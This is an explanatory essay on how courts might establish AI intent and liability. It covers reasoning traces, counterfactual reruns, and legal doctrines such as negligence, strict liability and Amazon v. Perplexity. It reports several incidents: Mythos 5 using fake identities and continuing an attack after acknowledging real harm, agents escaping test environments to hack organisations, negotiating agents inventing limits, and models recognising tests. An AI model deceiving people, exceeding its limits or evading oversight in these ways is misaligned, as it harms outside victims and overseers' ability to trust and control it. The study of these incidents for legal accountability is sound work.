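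If a thought doesn't appear in a model's trace, that is weak evidence that it played no part in the model's actions. In AISI's reruns, the models that attacked considered the possibility of real harm in their traces in 11 to 57 per cent of their attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the possibility may have played no part, or it may have affected the model's actions without appearing in the trace.

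A trace can also contain contradictory statements. In a larger set of AISI tests, models often wrote at one point in a run that the websites they were using were real and at another that they were simulated. Lawyers on both sides could quote a line that supports their case, so an adjudicator needs to see the whole trace.

A court may receive a summary of a system's reasoning instead of the original text. In that larger set, AISI did 600 runs of Mythos 5, 500 of them with only a summary of its reasoning. A summary might omit a hesitant sentence that matters, or make a muddled passage sound decided. Järviniemi and colleagues analysed the model's reasoning using the other 100 runs, which had the full text, but an ordinary claimant would probably have to ask a judge to order disclosure of the full text.

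Software that reads traces can be misled too. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A juror could make the same mistake after reading a calm explanation of why the target must be fictional.

### Running it again with one fact changed

A better way to find out what a system was pursuing is to change its circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test of intention. Under the test, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would have made that action as good for the agent as the one it took.

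In their first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

The test also works for an AI agent like the one that, in Nguyen and colleagues' mock-juror study, deleted a neighbour's business records while trying to speed up a slow website. Suppose a fast website is worth 10 points to the agent, any action it takes subtracts 1 point, and nothing else matters to it. The agent can delete the records or leave them alone.

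| What is guaranteed in advance | Value of deleting | Value of leaving them alone | Agent's choice | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | Delete | |
| The website will be fast | 9 | 10 | Leave alone | It intended to speed up the website |
| There will be enough disk space | 9 | 10 | Leave alone | It intended to free up space, as a means |
| The records are already useless to the neighbour but still take up space | 9 | 0 | Delete | The neighbour's loss was a side effect |

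The result depends on how the outcome is described. The agent intended to remove the files from the server but did not intend the neighbour to be worse off. For some legal claims, an intention to remove the files would be enough, so the parties would have to agree which outcome matters legally before an expert ran any tests.

The test covers only direct intent, which is close to acting "purposely" under the Model Penal Code. Bob still knowingly destroyed Alice's car, so an expert who reports that a harm was "unintended" in this sense has not shown that it was unforeseen.

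Nobody can look up how many points an outcome is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this gives the same answer as the original test for a system that always chooses its best option, whatever changes, and switches only when it gains by switching. They argue that OpenAI's GPT-4, which they tested, roughly met this condition, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models do.

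Testing a system under changed conditions can correct a mistaken inference about its goal. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. An observer would have inferred that the program's goal was to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before.

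Ward and colleagues used a medical example with GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

Another example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the researchers meant to change only whether the user already had this knowledge, and naming the explosive may also have affected the response. GPT-4 may not have identified what the instructions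 were for until it saw the name, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

An opposing expert would look for this kind of flaw. One safeguard is to make a change that should not matter and check that the behaviour stays the same. Ward and colleagues did this in a test where they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". GPT-4 stopped trying once the user said "banana", but kept trying when the user said "apple", which should not have made a difference.

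### What AISI's reruns found

AISI's reruns started from a summary of Mythos 5's work up to the point where it was about to submit its code. Models routinely write such summaries when the full record of a task becomes too long to work with. Järviniemi and colleagues first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 either resumed the task, with another program imitating the internet, or answered direct questions about the situation.

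When given about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack just as often as before. With all 16 facts, it continued in all 25 runs. AISI counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so not every run necessarily ended in a completed attack.

Information about the victim was not enough to stop Mythos 5, but an explicit instruction worked much better. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs, so it was able to stop.

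Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though its size depended on the question. When AISI asked whether an attack would harm real people, six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they answered yes. The gap was clear in only three models when AISI asked just whether the maintainer was real. A lawyer questioning a model could therefore get a more or less damaging contradiction by rewording the question.

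Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated and called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the company's finding as severe overreach and dishonesty. A claimant could use such a statement against Anthropic, but it does not settle whether the model had registered that real people were involved. The accounts were certainly fake, but if the model had treated everyone involved as a character in an exercise, using fake accounts would have been more like bluffing in a game than lying to a person.

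### Which findings the reruns support

The reruns support a limited finding of knowledge. They show that Mythos 5 could work out that an attack would harm a real person when it was given the relevant facts, but not that it had worked this out in July, when it had none of those facts. Without them, it was more likely to answer that the attack was acceptable.

A mistake about the maintainer was probably not the reason for the attack, since correcting the mistake in the reruns did not stop it. For a human defendant, this might make little difference, because the law of mistake usually depends on what the defendant believed, not what they would have done if they had known the truth. Someone who shoots at what they honestly believe is a dummy has not knowingly shot a person, even if they would have fired knowing it was a person.

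AISI did not run the test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose. It could have done so by giving Mythos 5 the protected data the model was looking for and checking whether the attack stopped, as the existing evidence suggests it would have. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably driven towards completing its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. If so, it intended to get the code accepted as a means of completing the task, and any harm to the maintainer would have been a side effect.

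In the runs where the model continued after writing that real people might suffer, the closest human state of mind is recklessness, because what it wrote is some evidence that it was aware of the risk. In the runs where it did not mention harm, its conduct looks more like negligence. The distinction could help show what kind of fault its developer should have looked for.

AISI's larger tests may be more useful in a real case. They put eight models through 100 invented scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, in 8 per cent. When Mythos 5 stopped short, the reasons in its traces were mostly practical obstacles, whereas those in Mythos 5.1's traces were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Results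 like these are relevant to constructive knowledge because they show what a developer could have learned by testing its model. They cannot show what Anthropic actually knew in July, because AISI ran the tests later.

Both Anthropic and AISI have questions to answer. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI admitted that the way it designed and set up the test had partly made the model's conduct possible.

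Reruns will be harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests, because a model that treats a rerun as a test may behave better than it did in the original event. In AISI's larger tests, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 per cent of runs that its alignment might be being tested. Later Anthropic models suggested this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether those later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

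In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked more often than it would have on the real internet because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the July incident.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this from a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of one set of test transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. An expert who relied on a rerun in court would also have to explain how any such recognition had affected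 the result.

### Who holds the records

Repeating such an experiment requires the exact model version, its settings, and the text it was working from. The developer or deployer normally has these, and the injured person does not. AISI could investigate the July incident because it had run the exercise itself and agreed terms with Anthropic, under which a few researchers on each side saw the unredacted transcripts.

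Independent reviewers have often had less access. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. AISI has since arranged for METR to see the transcripts of the July incident. Unlike a reviewer, a judge can order a company to hand over documents, but only if they still exist.

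The volume of material also makes proof difficult. After some earlier incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for similar behaviour. People could not have read them all, but a claimant would have good reason to ask for a check that didn't rely on the defendant's own model.

Ordinary logs, which record each action with its time, avoid many of the problems with traces. If a log shows that an agent opened a file at 14:02 and deleted it at 14:03, nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning. But engineers decide in advance what a log will contain, usually to help them find faults or save money. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of training exercises for lawyers, gives several examples. A company may log only one request in 100, delete records after 30 days, or record that "the service" answered without noting the model version. It may store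 which employee approved an action and when, but not how long the employee spent looking at it.

One of the exercises includes the claim that a log is "the first draft of its operator's defense". Questioning narrows this to a more defensible claim, which is that somebody designed the log, so lawyers should also ask for documents about its design. The same applies to safety scores like those in the Raine family's case, which may be stored without any record of who could see them.

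Common rules would help, but they are arriving slowly. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Six months may also be too short. The Raines sued OpenAI about four months after their son's death, but Mark Walters or Derek Mobley might have needed records to be kept for years.

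### Getting the evidence before a jury

The American rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside court, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But a hearsay statement has to come from a person, so courts have generally held that a machine's output is not hearsay. The rule may therefore not cover a chatbot's explanation of its own conduct, even though nobody can usefully cross-examine the chatbot. The party offering the explanation still has to show that it is authentic and relevant.

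Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close part of this gap. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would require an expert. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery described the proposal as still unsettled and said the advisory committee was due to return to it in the autumn.

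The rule would suit a case in which a lawyer asked one AI system to analyse why another had failed and offered its analysis to the jury. It would probably not affect a simple log of times and actions, which needs no expert opinion. Reasoning traces are harder to classify because a party could offer one as a record of what the system wrote, which would be fairly uncontroversial, or as proof of why the system acted, which would need testing. Whether or not the proposal is adopted, a judge could ask for expert evidence before letting a jury use a trace as proof of why the system acted.

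### From the system's characteristics to human fault

Even good evidence about a system must lead to a finding about a person or organisation. To make that connection, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts examine three features of a system after it has caused harm, and use each as a proxy for something the law normally looks for in people. The system's goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. Courts would then use a diagram of cause and effect to trace the findings back to the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone else who had altered the system. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not want AI systems to become legal persons.

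Mukherjee and Chang open with the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for any copying, the developer can say that the system has many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang want to stop each party from avoiding responsibility by pointing to the system's independence.

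Safety architecture is the most convincing of the three proxies, because people chose it. If an agent could create other agents without any limit on what they downloaded, a court could ask who had left out the limit and whether a careful company would have included it. A model's ability to predict consequences is less direct evidence. Mythos 5 could predict that an attack would hurt someone, but this does not mean that anyone at Anthropic foresaw the attack. It is better evidence that a safeguard was feasible, since a developer might have built in a check that asked the model whether its action would hurt someone before it acted.

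Goal-directedness is the weakest proxy for human intent, because a system can persistently pursue a goal in ways its developer never wanted, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Treating that persistence as the developer's intent would repeat the error of putting a person in the program's place, but this time the person would be a real defendant. Goal-directedness may still show that the developer needed to take more care, because a system that keeps looking for another route when blocked is more dangerous than one that gives up.

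## Keeping people answerable as AI agents act on their own

The more a system decides for itself, the harder it is to find a person whose knowledge or intention matches the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that someone is normally responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. For an ordinary machine, that person is the manufacturer, or an operator who ignored the manual. But a machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so eventually neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that, under its usual ideas of responsibility, nobody is to blame for some of the harm.

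John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who have been wronged often want somebody punished, and that compensation does not satisfy that wish. When a robot causes the harm, it is not a fit target for punishment, and the people who made or used it may have done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher warned that people might then look for a scapegoat.

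Gabriel Lima and colleagues found evidence of this wish in two studies with 3,559 participants, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that did harm, even though they did not think the machines had mental states. They also doubted that the punishment would deter anything or count as retribution, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets, which would leave the machines with no money to pay a fine. So the wish Danaher described seems real, but punishing the machine would probably not satisfy it. A jury that feels the same way may look for a person or company to punish instead.

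### Whether the gap comes from the legal test

One reply to Matthias is that the gap depends on what the law requires for liability. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives the example of a trading system that works out for itself how to manipulate a market. There may be nobody liable if the law requires intent to manipulate the market, but there probably is somebody if it is enough to have released a persistent system into a sensitive market without testing it.

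On one view, legal intention is a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts have often decided cases without establishing what anyone actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious.

This works well for compensation but less well for punishment, because a penalty depends partly on the wrongdoer's state of mind. Convicting the trading firm of deliberate manipulation because it had been careless would close the gap, but the conviction would no longer mean that the firm had acted deliberately. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is the hardest area. They would reserve criminal liability mainly for people who recklessly deploy a system, and they suggest new offences of exposing others to unjustified risk.

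The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias thought. It remains where the law rightly requires a guilty mind, and where someone was hurt even though everyone involved took reasonable care.

The main proposals for dealing with it ask an adjudicator to decide different things.

| Response | What the adjudicator must decide | Mistake it helps to prevent | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standard | Did the people behind the system take reasonable care? | Excusing a company because nobody meant the harm | Treating carelessness as if it were intention |
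| Imputation to the deployer | Did the system do wrong within the job it was given? | Letting a company owe less by replacing staff with software | Looking for the machine's motives |
| Strict product liability | Was the product defective, and did the defect cause the damage? | Making the victim prove what a company knew | Treating every bad outcome as a defect |
| Ban on blaming the machine | The usual questions, without one defence | Accepting "the AI did it" as an answer | Assuming the defendant must be liable |
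| Relative fault | How much did each company contribute? | Making one company answer for another's conduct | Relying on percentages that are less exact than they look |
| Legal personality for AI | Did the AI itself break the law? | Moving the AI's share of blame onto the victim | Giving judgment against a defendant with no money |
| Clearer jury instructions | The questions existing law already asks | Using the machine's "knowledge" as the company's | Expecting an instruction to fill a gap in the law |

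### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law sometimes requires a guilty state of mind because the requirement protects human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding of their threatening effect. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of being misunderstood. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin would drop the requirement when a program does the harm. The court would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

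They apply this to invented accusations like the one ChatGPT made about Mark Walters. They would compare the developer to the maker of a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The developer would have to choose its training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and warn users. A public figure would no longer have to prove that the developer knew a statement was false. Walters would still have needed evidence of what a careful developer would have done, which he did not offer.

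Although a program cannot be frightened into silence, a company that fears being sued may stop its chatbot from answering any question about a politician. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious defamer merely because readers want to hear what the defamer has to say. That is true, but it does not address accurate answers that a nervous company suppresses. A negligence standard reduces the problem, because a developer that takes reasonable precautions is not liable even when its model gets something wrong.

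They also propose that the law presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This is less convincing. The tort rule they cite treats people as intending results they know to be certain or substantially certain, and far more results are foreseeable than certain. A juror told that the law presumes a chatbot intended a death might also attribute that intention to the company. The presumption also seems unnecessary, since the test of reasonable care already applies to the people behind the program.

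A US Senate bill introduced in December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin mention, shows another way to use an objective standard. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain securities violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Making the defendant show what steps it took has a practical advantage, because the defendant usually has the records.

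Reasonable care still depends on what was foreseeable, and a developer may say that nobody could have predicted exactly how its agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would assign responsibility wrongly. Courts already require a defendant to foresee only the kind of harm, not how it came about. But if the kind of harm is described generally enough, every harm is foreseeable, since any software might do some damage.

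It may help to describe the harm just specifically enough that a careful company could have identified a precaution. If the harm is described as "an agent with a server password may delete other people's files", the company could have made the agent ask before deleting anything. "An agent may cause a loss" is too vague to identify any precaution.

### Treating the deployer as an employer

The employer's rule would make a company answer for its system's wrongs even if it had chosen and supervised the system carefully. The main reason, given by Ayres and Balkin, is that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

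Gervais and Nay add that a company that gives an agent more discretion should bear more of the risk, as it does with human staff. A company that tells its agent to "negotiate the best available terms" has chosen not to specify the terms. They also ran two experiments with AI agents. In 50 trials with successive obstacles, no agent drifted from its goal, although some stopped when the task was impossible. In simulated negotiations, agents used deception, including inventing limits on what they could accept.

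The researchers argue that deployers who know this can hardly be surprised when an agent misleads somebody. The experiments were small, and an AI coding tool designed them, ran them and did the first evaluation with little human guidance. They are therefore better evidence that such behaviour can happen than of how often it does.

Under the usual American rule, an employer is not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing something independent that was not meant to serve the employer at all. That rule depends on the employee's purpose, so applying it to software would again raise the question of what a machine intended. A court could avoid this by looking at the job the company gave the agent, including its standing instructions and the accounts it could use. If the agent did harm while carrying out that job, the company would be responsible, regardless of what the agent's reasoning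 trace contained.

It is also unclear who the employer would be. An employer usually hires, trains and supervises a human employee. An AI agent's developer trains it, the deployer decides where it works and the user tells it what to do. The employer's rule is therefore easiest to apply when one company does most of this, as when an airline runs a chatbot on its own website. It is harder to apply when a restaurant owner gives a general-purpose agent the password to a shared server.

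### Strict liability and the new European rules

Keepers of wild animals, and of domestic animals known to be unusually dangerous, have long been strictly liable for the injuries those animals cause. Gervais and Nay use this rule to show that a court can hold a person responsible for purposeful behaviour by something else without deciding what that thing intended. They note that the case against an AI developer is stronger in one respect, because AI systems, unlike dogs, are designed by people.

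The EU has chosen strict liability for defective software. Member states must bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the danger.

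The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and requires the court to presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant has shown they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It also remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce.

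For victims, the most valuable rule may be that another person's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes them. If a European court found a car like George McGee's defective, the bystanders could recover their full compensation from the manufacturer before the court decided the driver's share of the blame. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of that money from the driver. In Florida, Tesla owed the bystanders only 33 per cent of their compensation.

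However, the directive protects people, not companies, and does not cover purely financial losses or data used for work. Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover the price of a plane ticket, and a business could not have used it to claim for deleted records.

It also has a small responsibility gap of its own. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. A developer could raise it when an agent does something no researcher had seen before. The defence should become harder to use as researchers publish more about how agents misbehave.

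An adjudicator still has to decide what safety people are entitled to expect from a chatbot that can talk about anything. Knowing that someone died may make the answer seem obvious, so the adjudicator could first identify the missing safeguard and then ask whether, before anyone was hurt, people were entitled to expect it. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

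### Statutes about blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the harm. They may still argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

Suppose an agent deletes a neighbour's files. Under the statute, its developer may not argue that it is not responsible because the agent decided to do that by itself. The developer may still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion, or that the user gave a careless instruction. In practice, it could support either argument with much the same evidence about the agent's independence. The statute stops the developer from treating that independence as an excuse in itself, but does not keep the facts from the jury. Nor does it make the developer strictly liable, though a juror who hears only that the defence is banned might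 think it does.

Colorado's SB 189 covers software that materially influences an important decision, such as whom to hire. If the decision is unlawfully discriminatory, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative responsibility. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that a developer can be liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

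If an employer uses hiring software as advertised and it unlawfully rejects older applicants, both the employer and the software's developer may have to pay. If the employer instead rejects applicants using a program sold for scheduling interviews, only the employer is liable. This rule is sensible for specialised software, but it may be hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, whose developer may advertise it for almost any office task and then cite a warning in the manual to avoid liability.

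Lathrop GPM also notes that neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself. Otherwise, a large developer could require every small customer to cover its losses. But the law does not add to existing joint and several liability, so a victim may still be unable to collect one company's share. Nguyen and colleagues want to change that for careless users and deployers of generative AI. SB 189 also does not give people a new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Victims have to rely on existing discrimination law, and the attorney general enforces the new duties.

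### Making the system a legal person

A more radical proposal is to let people sue the AI system itself. Supporting this does not require believing that machines are conscious. Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, whose work Gervais and Nay discuss, treat legal personality as only a bundle of legal rules, so a legislature could give a machine a few duties and no rights. If the machine also had money or insurance, a victim could recover from it without finding a careless human, and a jury could assign the AI's share of fault to the AI itself.

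If an AI agent were a legal person, an adjudicator would have to decide whether it had broken the law, and possibly whether it knew or intended something. The agent would also need money to pay damages. A company could set up a risky agent as a separate legal person with very little money, then tell victims to sue the agent. Compulsory insurance would prevent that, but an insurer can also pay for harm done by software that is not a legal person. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, which raised the idea of "electronic persons", also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

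The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical argument against giving AI agents legal personality. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders. A court can find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent acts by itself, sometimes with no identifiable person in that role. This is a good reply to the common argument that software can be a legal person because companies are. It suggests that requiring every agent to have a named, responsible human by law would achieve more than giving agents legal personality.

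Some US states, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, have barred AI systems from being legal persons. These laws prevent a court from treating the machine as the wrongdoer, but they do not determine which human should pay. Gervais and Nay write that the law of several states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company would be the legal person, so a ban on personality for AI might not stop the company from shielding the people who set it up from liability.

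The public might not welcome the change either, since participants in Lima and colleagues' studies were unwilling to let machines own assets.

### Telling jurors what to decide

A judge can reduce some of these mistakes without a new statute. The judge could tell jurors at the start that the system's failures matter only as evidence about the people and companies responsible for it, then give them a verdict form with separate questions about each one. In a case like the Raines', the form might include questions about what OpenAI's managers knew about the safety scores, when they knew it and what they could have done. A juror who believes that ChatGPT "knew" about the danger would still have to answer those questions about the managers.

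Some participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gave the AI a share of fault. Jurors who hear the instruction before the evidence may never do so, which would leave them no share to reassign later. Avery's experiment on handovers suggests that information can change how people assign fault, although it did not test such an instruction.

A jury instruction cannot create liability where the law provides none. It also does not help a judge or tribunal member sitting alone. They would have to apply the same discipline in their written reasons, for instance by making a finding about a named person or organisation wherever a draft says that "the system knew".

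### Whose authority a shopping agent acts on

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that did what its users asked on a website whose owner objected. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

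On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and ordered it to keep its agents off Amazon, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended her order while it considered the case.

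On appeal, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Stockopedia reported both remarks.

On 4 August the court cancelled Chesney's order without needing to answer Hinderaker's question. It held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that, on the evidence so far, the customer using it, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges. Courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

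A customer can authorise the Assistant to spend the customer's money, but only Amazon can decide who may use its website. Chesney thought that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission and had lost it, but the appeal court thought that Perplexity was not the one using the website.

That is a reasonable way to read a law against hacking, but it would be a poor rule to apply to every dispute about the Assistant. Perplexity, not the customer who asks for a cheap kettle, decides through the product's design how the Assistant handles passwords and whether it tells Amazon that it is software. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, notes that Perplexity even used information about users' accounts to instruct the Assistant, and that the court did not think this gave Perplexity enough control. In a negligence claim, an adjudicator could ask separately who made each decision.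 The court left room for this, stating that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims.

California's AB 316 would not help Amazon much. Perplexity says that its customers, not its AI, were the ones using Amazon, and the statute lets a defendant argue that other people were responsible.

The customers may therefore be the ones at legal risk. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue them, and quotes a footnote under which Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, suggests that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. That choice could make the customer legally responsible for behaviour that the developer designed. Goldman expects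 courts to look more closely at what developers do to help, but nobody yet knows how much help would make the developer the one acting.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

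The new evidence could matter because the August ruling covered only the facts then before the court. If Perplexity's servers did more than the judges understood, it would be harder to say that only the customer was using the tool. On the contract claim, if the customer made the only relevant promise, Amazon will need to explain why Perplexity should pay when the Assistant breaks it.

### Agents that left their test environments

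In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These cases are simpler than *Amazon v. Perplexity* in one way, because no customer was giving instructions. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the company that ran the tool would therefore be the one that accessed the other computers.

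However, the CFAA generally requires intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at either company wanted these organisations hacked. Treating the agent as a tool establishes whose act it was, but not that anyone intended it. This is a real case of the responsibility gap. A prosecutor who used the agent's persistence to prove human intent would be attributing to people a purpose they did not have.

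The other legal tests give clearer answers. Negligence would depend on whether the company had isolated its test well enough, given what it knew about its agents. The employer's rule would depend on whether the agent was still doing the job the company had set. An agent that hacks an outside system to finish its exercise arguably is, just as an employee who copies a competitor's files to meet a deadline is trying to serve the employer. In a California court, AB 316 would stop either company from arguing that its agent caused the harm autonomously, but the company could still argue that the breakout was unforeseeable. The EU's product rules would do little for the victims, because they were organisations and the models being tested may not have been on the market.

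Developers will find it harder to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. Before these incidents, a developer might have said it did not expect an agent to leave its test environment and attack a stranger. A developer that runs a similar test now has been warned, and it could be found reckless if its managers know the risk and go ahead without better safeguards. Gervais and Nay make the same point about evidence of agents' behaviour in general.

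The European Commission is treating the incidents as a regulatory matter. Its AI Office has had power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

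The Commission could impose a fine without having to show what an agent knew or what anyone intended. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That standard is objective and would apply even if a breakout had done no damage. But a fine would not compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered, which would have to bring their own claims.

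The Act may not apply at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that the exclusion for real-world testing covers only deliberate trials, and that they never meant to test anything on strangers' computers.

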